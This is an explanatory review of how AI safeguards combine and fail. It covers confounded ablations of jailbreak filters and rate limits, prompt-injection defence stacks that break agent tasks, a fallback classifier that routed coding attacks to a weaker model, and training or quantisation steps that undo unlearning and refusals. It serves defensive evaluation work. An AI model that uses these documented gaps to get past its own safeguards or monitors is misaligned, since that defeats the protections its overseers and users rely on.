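An ablation is confounded when adding or removing a safeguard also changes something else that affects the result. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) is an unusually clear example. It used an automated scanner to attack four small web servers, which were stubs that echoed prompts and leaked planted secrets, with no language model behind them. The first server had no safeguards. The second had only a filter that refused requests matching eight known jailbreak patterns. The third had only usage limits: a cap on answer length, a list of permitted models, and a maximum of five requests per second. The fourth had the filter, the usage limits, a login for its tools, and a scrubber that removed credentials from text.

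The scanner used 17 attack probes, each of which could produce several findings. A finding is one response that shows a weakness.

| Weakness | No safeguards | Filter only | Usage limits only | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
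| Excessive use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The two servers with totals of 25 and 6 each added one group of safeguards to the undefended server. The server with usage limits did not have the filter, so the totals of 40, 25, 6 and 0 do not show the effect of adding safeguards one after another.

The jailbreak result for the usage limits is strange because nothing in that server examined the content of prompts. The scanner sent all its probes from one address in a single session. Once it exceeded five requests per second, the server rejected further requests regardless of content. As a result, many attacks got no answer, and the scanner recorded no weakness for them. Of the 34 findings that disappeared, only 10 concerned the excessive use that the limits were meant to prevent.

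Maiorano later sent 60 attack prompts and 300 paraphrases slowly enough to stay below the rate limit. The server with only usage limits blocked none of them. Its block rate had been 98–100% in an earlier, faster run.

Repeating the experiment would not have exposed the error, since Maiorano ran each configuration ten times and got identical counts. Testers can avoid the problem by giving each attack a fresh session and address, spacing out the requests, and recording "too many requests" errors separately from refusals. They should still test bursts of requests, because a rate limit slows down an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, though not one who already has a working jailbreak and needs to send it only once.

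The paraphrases also showed how much the filter's measured contribution depended on the wording of the prompts. The filter had removed all 12 jailbreak findings in the original scan, but in the slower test it blocked 4 of 20 jailbreak prompts and only 5 of their 100 paraphrases.

### What a log of every verdict adds

Most stacks stop processing a request as soon as one safeguard blocks it. An ordinary log therefore shows which safeguard blocked the request, but not whether the later ones would have blocked it too. Testers can instead run every safeguard on every attack and record all the results, while withholding the answers from users.

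Suppose 100 attacks reach a stack with an input classifier and an output classifier. The ordinary log shows 80 blocks by the first and 15 by the second, which makes the output classifier look minor. A log of every verdict might show this:

| | Output classifier blocks | Output classifier allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Input classifier blocks** | 70 | 10 |
| **Input classifier allows** | 15 | 5 |

The output classifier would have blocked 85 attacks by itself, more than the input classifier. Removing the input classifier would let 10 more attacks through, and removing the output classifier would let 15 more through. The Shapley values are 45 attacks for the input classifier and 50 for the output classifier. Testers can calculate all three measures from one run, without switching off either classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed published their results for each harmful goal, so other researchers can recalculate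 the estimates.

The model has to draft answers to requests that the stack would normally have blocked, so that the output classifier can judge them. This takes extra computation and produces harmful text that testers must store safely. The method also works only if safeguards do nothing but block. If one rewrites or redirects prompts, removing it changes what the other safeguards receive, and their earlier verdicts no longer apply. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran every BARBICAN configuration live for this reason.

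Their logs were still useful because they recorded 51 fields for every prompt. When they switched off BARBICAN's classifier and treated its inputs as allowed, a later rule blocked 6,767 of the 7,453 anyway. Normally, the gateway blocked almost all of these inputs before the rule could act on them. In the logs, they also found a store of known attack patterns, not mentioned in the design documents, that had blocked 2,132 prompts outright.

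Maiorano had the same difficulty with a fifth server, which put the full stack's safeguards in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This server blocked exactly as many prompts as the filter alone, and Maiorano concluded that the model's safety training had added nothing measurable on this set. However, the filter ran first, so the prompts it blocked never reached the model. The scoring also recognised a refusal only by the filter's stock phrase or an error code, so a refusal in Gemini's own words could have counted as a successful attack. Testing the model on every prompt and recording its refusals separately would have shown whether its safety training added anything.

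### Claude Fable 5.1 with and without injection probes

Some developers now publish test results for commercial models with and without particular safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often prompt injections succeeded with and without a set of probes, which flag text in tool results that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser test, the protected version also had a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

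| Test | Successful attempts without | Successful attempts with | Scenarios breached without | Scenarios breached with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The probes stopped about 78% of otherwise successful attempts by each of the two coding attackers. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the stronger attacker got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely get so many attempts, because repeated failures make detection more likely. The probes are therefore much more useful in a product that detects and stops persistent attackers than in one that lets them keep trying.

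The unchanged result for computer use is weak evidence about the probes, because only 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded without them. On the previous model, Claude Fable 5, they lowered attack success in the same test from 2.50% to 1.93%. The measured effect of safeguards in the browser test also depends on how well the model resists attacks by itself. VentureBeat reports that safeguards cut successful browser attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, a drop of 31 points, compared with less than 3 points for Fable 5.1. On both models, the safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks that got past the model.

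These figures are closer to removal values than to the effect of adding safeguards to a bare model, because Anthropic left its misuse classifiers running throughout. When those classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, they pass it to Opus 4.8. According to logs of which model answered, this safeguard was involved in nearly all the successful coding attacks. Opus 4.8 received 95% of the original attacker's requests, and none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. Opus 4.8 received about 64% of the stronger attacker's requests, which implies that nearly nine in ten of the attacks passed to it succeeded. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. Anthropic says it is working on the interaction between its classifiers.

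This problem did not show up on a frozen benchmark of 1,804 attacks collected from public competitions. The attack success rate was 0.06% when a fallback model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. The benchmark also used different scenarios, so the frozen attacks may not be the only reason the problem did not appear.

The logs don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that Opus 4.8 received. The classifiers determined which model answered each request, so the two sets of requests may have differed in difficulty. Gray Swan, the security company that supplied the coding attacker, also trained it against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1. That probably favours the newer model, and the probes too if Gray Swan never trained the attacker against them. To measure how much the fallback reduces resistance to attacks, Anthropic would have to run the same scenarios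 with the fallback switched off and retrain the attacker for each configuration.

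## How the order of runtime safeguards changes the result

Some runtime safeguards only allow or block what they receive. Others change it, for example by paraphrasing a prompt, marking text as untrusted or deleting part of a document. When every safeguard in a stack only allows or blocks, they all check the same text, and their order does not affect what gets through. A safeguard that changes the text also changes what later safeguards check, so the order can determine whether an attack succeeds or a legitimate task fails.

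### Safeguards that only block

Suppose a classifier uses 1 unit of computation per request and a language-model judge uses 50. Each would block 200 of 1,000 requests, including 100 that both would block.

| Order | Requests blocked | Computation used | Blocks logged for the classifier | Blocks logged for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier first | 300 | 41,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Judge first | 300 | 50,800 | 100 | 200 |

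Both orders block the same 300 requests, because a request gets through only if both safeguards allow it. Running the classifier first saves about a fifth of the computation. The order also affects the log, which attributes the 100 requests that both safeguards would block to whichever one runs first.

Besanson (2026) proves in *One Gate Is Not Enough* that if no control on an AI agent's actions changes the action or the information about it, the final verdict does not depend on the controls' order, and adding a control never lets more through. The proof assumes that all the controls evaluate the same action in the same state. A rate limit can break that assumption. When it runs before a classifier, it counts the requests that the classifier goes on to block. Running it after the classifier excludes those requests from the count, so an attacker gets more attempts before hitting the limit.

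### Safeguards that change what others check

Programmers have long known about a version of this problem. MITRE's *CWE-179*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that check an input and then modify it. In one example, a script rejects any folder name with two dots in a row, because that sequence could lead outside the user's own folder. The script then deletes every tilde, so a name containing ".~." passes the check and then becomes "..". MITRE recommends converting an input to its final form before checking it.

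Not every safeguard should run last, however. A filter that looks for odd wording has to run before a paraphraser, because the paraphraser removes that wording. A classifier that looks for harmful meaning may work better after the paraphraser.

Besanson simulated a purchasing agent with one control that replaces unreliable prices and another that caps the value of an order. In one case, an order appeared to cost 31.06, below its cap of 35.54, but correcting the price raised the cost to 40.02. If the controls had judged only the original order, the agent would have exceeded the cap. This happened in 239 of 10,164 decisions in one run. Besanson deliberately set each cap between the original and corrected costs, so the run shows that the fault is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. When every control judged the corrected order, there were no violations in any of 30 runs.

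Even with rechecking, the order of two safeguards can affect the result if both make changes. Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 wants 20 units of something listed at 4 each, but the true price is 10. One control corrects prices, and another reduces purchases to fit the budget. If the price correction comes first, the purchase costs 200 and the budget control reduces it to 10 units. If the budget control comes first, it changes nothing because the listed cost is only 80. The correction then raises the cost to 200, and a final check blocks the purchase, so the agent buys nothing. Both results stay within the budget. Besanson compared two such controls on 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets, and their order changed the result in 86.

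Besanson therefore recommends treating the order as part of a system's policy, with its own version history. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that operate a control room, runs its ten optional safeguards in a fixed order. A lock that prevents the agents from silencing certain alarms runs after an AI adviser, so it still applies if someone overrides the adviser's veto. The simulator will not start if a safeguard is switched on without another it depends on.

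Knowing which safeguards change the text reduces the number of orders to test. Seven safeguards can run in 5,040 orders. If only one of them changes the text, the verdict depends only on which of the other six run before it and which run after, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements to test.

### Stacking defences against prompt injection

Chen and colleagues studied how 13 defences behave together in one AI agent. All target indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads while working for someone else. Nine change or filter the text that the model reads, one limits the available tools, one checks proposed actions, and two clean the content that tools return.

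The researchers chose five stacks of four defences, then tested every smaller stack they could make by removing defences without reordering the rest. This produced the 66 configurations counted earlier. The tasks covered banking, travel, office work and workplace chat, and the agent's model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Other experiments brought the total to 26,222 runs. No two of the 66 configurations contain the same defences in different orders, so the evidence about order comes from smaller experiments in which the researchers swapped two defences on the same task.

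They looked most closely at a stack with these four defences:

- **Text marker:** inserts marker strings into untrusted text.
- **Injection remover:** deletes suspicious text from what tools return.
- **Action checker:** compares each proposed tool call with the user's request.
- **Command remover:** deletes text that looks like a command to an AI.

The table compares it with two pairs. The tailored attacks used knowledge of each stack's defences and their order. The last column shows how often the same attacks succeeded on the undefended agent.

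| Configuration | Benign completion | Success of standard attacks | Success of tailored attacks | Same tailored attacks, no defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 80.0% | 13.3% | | |
| Delimiters and tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Action checker and command remover | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| Four-defence stack | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

With the four-defence stack, the agent completed only two of 40 ordinary tasks. The stack's perfect score against standard attacks is weak evidence of protection, because the agent could hardly act. In 240 attacked runs, it never made a tool call that could change anything, such as sending a message or editing a file.

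Attacks tailored to each stack succeeded 8.0% of the time against both the four-defence stack and the pair of delimiters and tool filter. The rates are not directly comparable because the attacks differed, but they don't justify the four-defence stack's loss of usefulness. An automated search with up to five attempts per task also got past each of the three stacks on one task out of eight or ten. The attack that beat the four-defence stack failed when replayed on the undefended agent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the search adapting to the stack's changes to the text, although a single success could be luck.

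The stack's completion rate was lower than the component scores would suggest. With each of the four defences tested alone, the agent completed between 57.5% and 72.5% of ordinary tasks. If each defence had independently reduced the completion rate by the same proportion as it did alone, the agent would have completed about 40% of tasks with the stack.

This result was even harder to predict from the papers that introduced the two removers. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) reported that its command remover cut attack success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 16.0% to 0.8% without a significant loss of task completion. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported attack success below 1% for its injection remover with any of three capable models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the removers used alone were much weaker, lowering attack success from 13.3% to 8.8% and 9.2%.

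Chen and colleagues' command remover also calls a language model, whereas Das and colleagues trained a small classifier to tag commands word by word, partly so that the defence itself could not follow an injected instruction. Chen and colleagues' result therefore applies to the implementations they tested and the code connecting them. Other versions of the same defences might combine better.

### Why the four-defence stack failed

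Three of the researchers compared each of the 38 failed tasks with runs of the same task under single defences and smaller stacks. They attributed 30 of the failures (79%) to interactions between defences. In 12 of these, one defence had visibly changed or removed information that another used. In the other 18, the full stack failed in a way that no defence did alone. Of the other eight failures, six also occurred with a single defence and two were unclear. The most common visible symptom was a malformed tool request.

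The group of 18 is defined by its outcome, so it could include some failures caused by random variation in the agent. But chance cannot explain most of the damage, because leaving out the command remover raised benign completion from 5.0% to 57.5%, and leaving out the action checker raised it to 52.5%. Leaving out either of the other two safeguards raised it much less.

Task completion was 67.5% with the text marker alone and 72.5% with the command remover alone, but 20.0% with both. Adding the injection remover to this pair raised completion to 52.5%, so an extra defence does not always lower completion further.

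To find the causes, Chen and colleagues ran 20 paired comparisons on a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most comparisons used two defences and changed one thing at a time. The team found three causes: lost information, defences applied in the wrong order, and defences that act on too much text.

Even a seemingly harmless edit by a defence can remove information that a task needs. One user dictated a message beginning "Congrats", and a paraphraser changed that word to "Congratulations". The agent sent the message to the right person but failed the task, which required the exact wording. In another task, the agent had to post in the chat channel with the most members. It read the membership lists and chose the right channel, but the action checker never received the lists and blocked the post. Giving the checker the lists fixed the problem in three repeated comparisons, and withholding only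 the lists brought it back. The failure also occurred when the action checker was the only defence, so it came from a missing input in the checker's setup and not from stacking.

The clearest example of an order effect involves the text marker and the command remover. The agent must copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The marker adds an eight-character string after each word, and the command remover skips any text shorter than eight characters. In the table, each X stands for one marker character.

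| Step | Marker first | Command remover first |
|---|---|---|
| Original title | "Help me", 7 characters | "Help me", 7 characters |
| First defence | Marker produces "HelpXXXXXXXX meXXXXXXXX", 23 characters | Remover skips the title because it is too short |
| Second defence | Remover examines the longer text and deletes "Help" as a command | Marker adds its strings to the intact title |
| Agent writes | " me" | "Help me" |

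The second order also gave the correct result in three further repetitions. Swapping the defences works here because the command remover never processes the title, but it does not make the remover more accurate. A longer title such as "Help me move house" would exceed the limit in either order, and the remover might still delete "Help".

Order can also affect the number of model calls without changing the result. In another task, marking the names "Emma" and "Johnson" made both long enough for the command remover to examine. Running the remover first cut the calls from 28 to 22, and the agent completed the task either way.

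A defence acts too broadly when it alters text that the system needs unchanged. The text marker changed the file number "3", the agent passed the altered number to a tool, and the tool could not find the file. Exempting file numbers from marking fixed this, but exempting them only from the command remover did not, because the remover could no longer recognise a marked number as a number. The command remover also deleted the delimiters that another defence had placed around outside text. In one travel task, only 18 of 26 tool results still had both delimiters when they reached the model.

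### Repairs that worked and repairs that failed

Chen and colleagues tested three repairs on full sets of 40 ordinary and 240 attacked runs. Each repair preserved some information without changing the order of the defences.

| Stack | Repair | Benign completion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-defence stack | Keep a record of where each piece of cleaned text came from | 5.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
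| Paraphraser, relevance filter, repeated instructions and action checker | Keep the user's original request beside the paraphrase | 32.5% → 40.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |
| Delimiters, tool filter and command remover | Put the delimiters back after cleaning | 50.0% → 52.5% | 3.3% → 0.0% |

The first repair raised the number of completed tasks from 2 to 14 out of 40, which is too large a change to dismiss as noise. The other two repairs added three completed tasks and one, so their effect on usefulness is uncertain. Restoring the delimiters did seem to improve security, because eight attacks succeeded before the repair and none did afterwards.

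Removing a safeguard sometimes increased task completion more than repairing the stack did. Without the command remover, the four-defence stack completed 57.5% of tasks, and one attack in 240 succeeded. Adding the command remover to delimiters and the tool filter lowered completion from 77.5% to 50.0%, and the repair recovered only one more task. Developers should compare the repaired stack with the smaller one before deciding to maintain the repair.

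Several other repairs failed. When the stack contained both removers, either order deleted details that the agent needed. Applying both to the original text and merging their edits lost the same details. Recording where text came from did not help when an earlier defence had already deleted the text. Swapping defences can prevent a change from triggering a later mistake, as with "Help me", but it can't preserve details that both defences would delete.

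The successful repairs also need new security tests, because Chen and colleagues ran their tailored attacks only on the original stacks. Exempting a field from marking or cleaning could let an attacker put text there that the defences no longer change. This risk is more than theoretical, because the automated search often produced attacks that looked like ordinary task data.

### Reversing two changes to the prompt

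In CASCADE, Luo and Han attacked two safeguards in both orders. One, the reminder, adds text about the model's duty to answer responsibly. The other adds ten examples of the model refusing harmful requests, and neither safeguard blocks anything itself.

| Order | Average reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder, then refusal examples | 21.9% | −9.7% |
| Refusal examples, then reminder | 30.5% | −13.9% |

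Adding the examples first gave more protection but reduced answer quality more, so neither order is better for every purpose. Because Luo and Han measured the two effects on different models, the table cannot show the exact trade-off for any one model.

About two-thirds of the gap between the two orders' averages comes from one attack on GPT-3.5. That attack, which uses an optimised template, succeeded on 78% of harmful goals with the reminder first and 22% with the examples first. Across all ten combinations of attack and model, adding the examples first did better in five, worse in four and equally well in one, often by only a few points. The order clearly mattered for that one attack on GPT-3.5, but the results don't support a general rule about which safeguard should come first.

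### How far the results carry over

With 40 ordinary runs per configuration, one task changes benign completion by 2.5 points. The approximate 95% confidence interval for benign completion is 1% to 17% for the four-defence stack and 22% to 50% after the repair. Doubling the sample left the unrepaired stack at 6.3%, so its failure on Gemini 2.5 Flash is well established. The success rate of the tailored attacks is less certain, since eight successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%.

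The choice of model matters more than the sample size. With the same four-defence stack, Qwen-Max completed 47.5% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 50.0%. With only the delimiters and tool filter, they completed 62.5% and 67.5%, leads of 15 and 17.5 points, compared with 72.5 on Gemini. The near-total failure therefore depends on how Gemini 2.5 Flash handles this stack, perhaps through the malformed tool requests that the audit found. The audit covered only the Gemini failures, so its figure of 79% may not apply to the other models.

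Chen and colleagues also tested whether lessons from the repairs would help with new combinations. They used 12 cases to write ten rules, such as keeping the user's original request available and protecting file numbers from rewriting, and later added a rule for choosing stacks. They then had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repair six pairs of defences that they hadn't used to write the rules.

| Guidance given to Codex | Benign completion | Tasks completed under attack |
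|---|---|---|
| None (original pairs, no repair) | 66.7% | 60.1% |
| Source code only | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Source code and records of earlier repairs | 91.7% | 78.8% |
| Source code and the rules | 100.0% | 87.2% |

The rules produced the best results overall, although they led to only six more completed benign tasks than source code alone. They also prevented some harmful repairs. One pair already completed every benign task, and Codex's repair lowered this to 71.4% when it had only the source code. When Codex had the rules, completion stayed at 100%.

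This is encouraging evidence that the rules transfer to similar stacks, but the test was fairly easy. The pairs were new, but some of the individual defences had appeared in the cases used to develop the rules. All six stacks had only two defences and ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model used to develop the repairs. No attack succeeded in the scored runs even before Codex made changes, so the experiment provides much better evidence about restoring usefulness than about preserving security. A harder test would use unfamiliar defences in longer stacks, on several models, with attacks tailored to each repaired version.

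## How the order of training steps changes the safety that survives

Developers can swap the order of two runtime safeguards by editing a configuration, but they have to retrain the model to swap two training steps. They therefore seldom learn what the other training order would have produced. The order still matters because a training-time safeguard shares its weights with everything else the model learns, and a later step can weaken it even when that step has a harmless purpose.

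### Why training steps do not commute

Most models go through several of these steps, usually in roughly this order:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals |
| Preference optimisation | Training makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones |
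| Reinforcement learning | The model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well |
| Unlearning | Training suppresses particular knowledge, such as hazardous biology |
| Quantisation | The developer rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory |

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual sequence after pretraining, in which fine-tuning makes useful behaviours available and preference optimisation then adjusts how likely the model is to produce each one. Quantisation is not a training step, but it changes the weights, so it can also change safety.

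Training steps generally give different results in a different order, because each one starts from the weights that the last one left. Suppose safety training moves a single weight halfway towards 10, and helpfulness training moves it halfway towards 0. If the weight starts at 4 and safety training comes first, it moves to 7, and helpfulness training then moves it to 3.5. If helpfulness training comes first, the weight moves to 2, and safety training then moves it to 6. In both cases, the weight ends up closer to the target of the last step.

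Order also matters because, in reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so an earlier step changes the data that the later step uses. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this argument and supports it with evidence that checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) with the same accuracy responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning.

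Practitioners disagree about the best order. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends preference optimisation before reinforcement learning, because otherwise the model may lose a guardrail in exchange for a slightly higher task completion rate. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe puts the reward for human preferences last, on the grounds that models can exploit it more easily than rewards for correct reasoning or code. Its developers report that this order worked, but did not show that it was the best.

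### Two measures of order effects

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, introduced the standard way to measure how well such steps combine. They tested 417 combinations of unlearning, compression, and knowledge editing (which changes individual facts), mainly on Llama-3 8B. Compression was either quantisation or pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero.

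Let κ be a score from 0 to 1 for the goal of one step, such as the share of edited facts that the model gets right. Write κ(A→B) for that score when A comes before B. The two measures are:

order-free error = 1 − max[κ(A→B), κ(B→A)]

order sensitivity = |κ(A→B) − κ(B→A)|

Order-free error is how far the better order falls short of a perfect score, and order sensitivity is how much the score drops if a developer chooses the worse order. If researchers vary a setting such as the amount of compression, each order's score becomes a curve. Order-free error is the area above the higher curve, and order sensitivity is the area between the two curves.

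In the published definition of order-free error, the text refers to the maximum of the two curves and to best-case error, but the printed formula has a minimum. The formula above uses the maximum because the results show that Kolbeinsson and colleagues used it. For one pair of steps, they report an error of 0.00 and a sensitivity of 1.0, so the edits succeeded completely in one order and failed completely in the other. The maximum gives an error of 0 for that pair, while the minimum would give 1.

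Subtracting both measures from 1 gives the score in the worse order. The table applies this to some of the published results.

| Pair of steps | Outcome | Better order | Worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-difference unlearning and SparseGPT pruning | Accuracy on hazardous questions (lower is better) | 28% | 50% |
| RMU unlearning and SparseGPT pruning | Accuracy on hazardous questions (lower is better) | 28% | 30% |
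| Edits by fine-tuning and GPTQ quantisation | Edit success | 79% | 43% |
| MEMIT edits and Wanda pruning | Edit success | 95% | 71% |

The hazardous questions cover biology and cybersecurity and have four possible answers, so a model with no knowledge of these topics would score about 25% by guessing. In the first row, unlearning before pruning brought the score close to 25%, but when pruning came first, the model still answered half the questions correctly. The second unlearning method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted topics, and its result barely depended on the order.

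Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that unlearning should generally come before compression, although quantising first sometimes worked better with gradient-difference unlearning. Compressing first also looked better with gradient ascent, a cruder method, but gradient ascent forgets so poorly that the comparison means little. The experiment may also have favoured unlearning first, because models in the compress-first group were usually compressed twice. Most compressed models have to be decompressed before further training, so the researchers compressed them again afterwards.

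For editing, the best order depended on the compression method. Edits were more successful when made before quantisation with GPTQ but after quantisation with AWQ, even though both methods quantised to the same number of bits. A general knowledge test would not have revealed these differences. With MEMIT editing and Wanda pruning, the order changed edit success by 24 points but the test score by less than one point.

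### Why rounding can undo unlearning

Unlearning first may be the better order, but quantising the model afterwards can still restore much of the knowledge it was meant to forget. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, credit Zhang and colleagues with first reporting this problem in 2024. In their own tests on BBC News articles, unlearned models kept about 13% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before 4-bit quantisation and had about 54% after it.

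The arithmetic of rounding explains much of this. Quantisation to *N* bits replaces each weight *w* with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight)/(2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1)

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.7, and unlearning moves another weight from 0.32 to 0.29. With 4 bits the step size is 0.1, so both values round to 0.3 and quantisation erases the change. With 8 bits the step size is about 0.0055, so they stay distinct at roughly 0.320 and 0.292. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that many unlearning methods keep their changes small to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Those changes are often smaller than a 4-bit step.

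Wang and colleagues add that even a small shift in an unlearned model's weights tends to bring the forgotten material back. Their remedy simulates the rounding of weights in quantisation during unlearning, and changes only the layers that matter most for forgetting. With one unlearning method, quantisation raised the model's score on the forgotten articles from 28.9 to 50.1, and the remedy lowered the quantised model's score to 28.3. But quantisation had also restored knowledge the model was meant to keep, and the remedy removed much of that too, lowering the quantised model's score on it from 47.7 to 32.8.

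Other unlearning methods may avoid the problem. *KUDA* (2026), which changes the model's internal representations, reports forgetting that survives both 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation, with some loss of general ability. Quantising before unlearning is not a reliable solution, since *QUAIL* (2026) notes that existing unlearning methods also falter on already-quantised models.

Quantisation can weaken refusals as well. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), 4-bit quantisation lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, the most robust model on the exams, by only 1.7% on a medical exam, but lowered its refusal rate for harmful medical requests by 17.8%. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that 6–21% of test items that had shown no bias became biased at 3 bits, a change that standard quality measures did not detect. The effect is not always harmful, however. *Is 4-Bit Quantization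 More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that earlier audits of refusals found effects in opposite directions, depending on the model and the method. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction to a score measured at full precision.

### Models that look alike and then diverge

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that a good safety result after one training step does not predict how much safety will survive the next. Testing after each step may therefore not give early warning of such losses.

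The experiment started with OLMo-2-1B, a partly trained model with one billion parameters that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, about 1% of its earlier training. They trained one copy on ordinary web pages and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six then received the same fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed by the same preference optimisation for general helpfulness.

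The table shows refusal of harmful requests, averaged over three test sets. It includes a control model that skipped the extra text.

| Last text before fine-tuning | Refusal after fine-tuning | Points lost in preference optimisation | Refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 | 64.2% |
| Web pages | 89.5% | 32.2 | 57.3% |
| No extra text | 87.6% | 37.8 | 49.8% |

After fine-tuning, a developer would have had no reason to prefer the model trained on safety text, because it refused slightly less than the web model and was about equal in ability and instruction following. The difference appeared only in the next step, and it varied by test set, at 16.2 points on one but 3.3 and 5.2 on the others.

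Training on essays and guidelines about how AI should behave gave almost no overall protection, although they contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did. Training on mathematics did not help. Synthetic educational text helped on some tests, and that model's final refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety-text model's. This makes it harder to attribute the protection to safety content alone.

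Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order by training two further models on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. Preference optimisation then reduced refusal on the three test sets by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points in the model trained on the safety text last, an average of about 21 points. In the model trained on the safety text first, it reduced refusal by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, an average of about 36.

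The main result also held when the researchers replaced preference optimisation with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both models learned to solve about 59% of the problems, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web model and 6.1 in the safety-text model. In Pythia-1B, which belongs to another model family, preference optimisation reduced refusal by 25.3 and 10.5 points respectively, though the two versions were less closely matched beforehand.

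The protection faded as the safety text became a smaller part of the model's total training. It was 9.1 points when the researchers added the text after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. These figures include some test prompts that overlap with the safety text, so the first is slightly higher than the 8.2 points in the table. The 3.0 figure is uncertain because it varied by 4.5 points between runs. In a separate check at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, shrinking the safety text to 5 million tokens also removed most of the effect. If the effect depends on the safety text's share of training, a model that has seen 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the original share.

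The safety-text model's additional refusals did not clearly reduce harm. The model also refused more harmless requests on OR-Bench, and a classifier that scored the answers for harmfulness showed at most a weak difference between the two models. Developers who repeat this experiment should therefore measure harmful answers and false refusals separately.

### Training two objectives in both orders

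Few researchers have trained a larger model with the steps in both orders. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, did this with two training steps for a Korean assistant. Safety training taught the model to withhold judgement when a question about social groups lacked the information to answer it. Compliance training taught it to include standard warnings when discussing investments.

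| Final step | Stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions | Required warnings detected |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance training | 7.6% | 95.6% |
| Safety training | 2.7% | 89.3% |

Each objective did better when its training came last, as in the example with a single weight. Han trained only one model in each order, so chance could account for some of the gap. To estimate how much, Han repeated the safety step on its own with two new random seeds. These models differed by 1.5 to 1.9 points in their rate of stereotyped answers, compared with 4.8 points between the two orders.

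*OrthAlign* (2025) shows how an average can hide the same kind of shift. It describes a training method designed to stop objectives from interfering with each other. Training harmlessness first gave a harmlessness score of 88.1 and a helpfulness score of 71.1. The reverse order gave 92.7 and 61.9. The averages, 79.6 and 77.3, are similar, but a user would notice the nine-point drop in helpfulness.

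The order of fine-tuning tasks can affect a model's safety even when none of the tasks is safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same four ordinary tasks in two orders. With randomly selected examples, attack success was 7.8% for the first order and 15.5% for the second. With a method that penalises changes to important weights, the first order was less safe, at 15.5% against 12.8%. With the paper's own selection method, attack success was about 1% for both. Which order is safer may therefore depend on the training method.

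The order of examples within a training step seems to matter less. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compared three versions of preference data, labelled as harmless-first, harmful-first and mixed. In each of the four models measured directly, refusal of harmful requests varied by less than one point across the versions. Training software often shuffles its data, which would remove most of the difference between them.

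### Unsafe answers across the stages of OLMo 3

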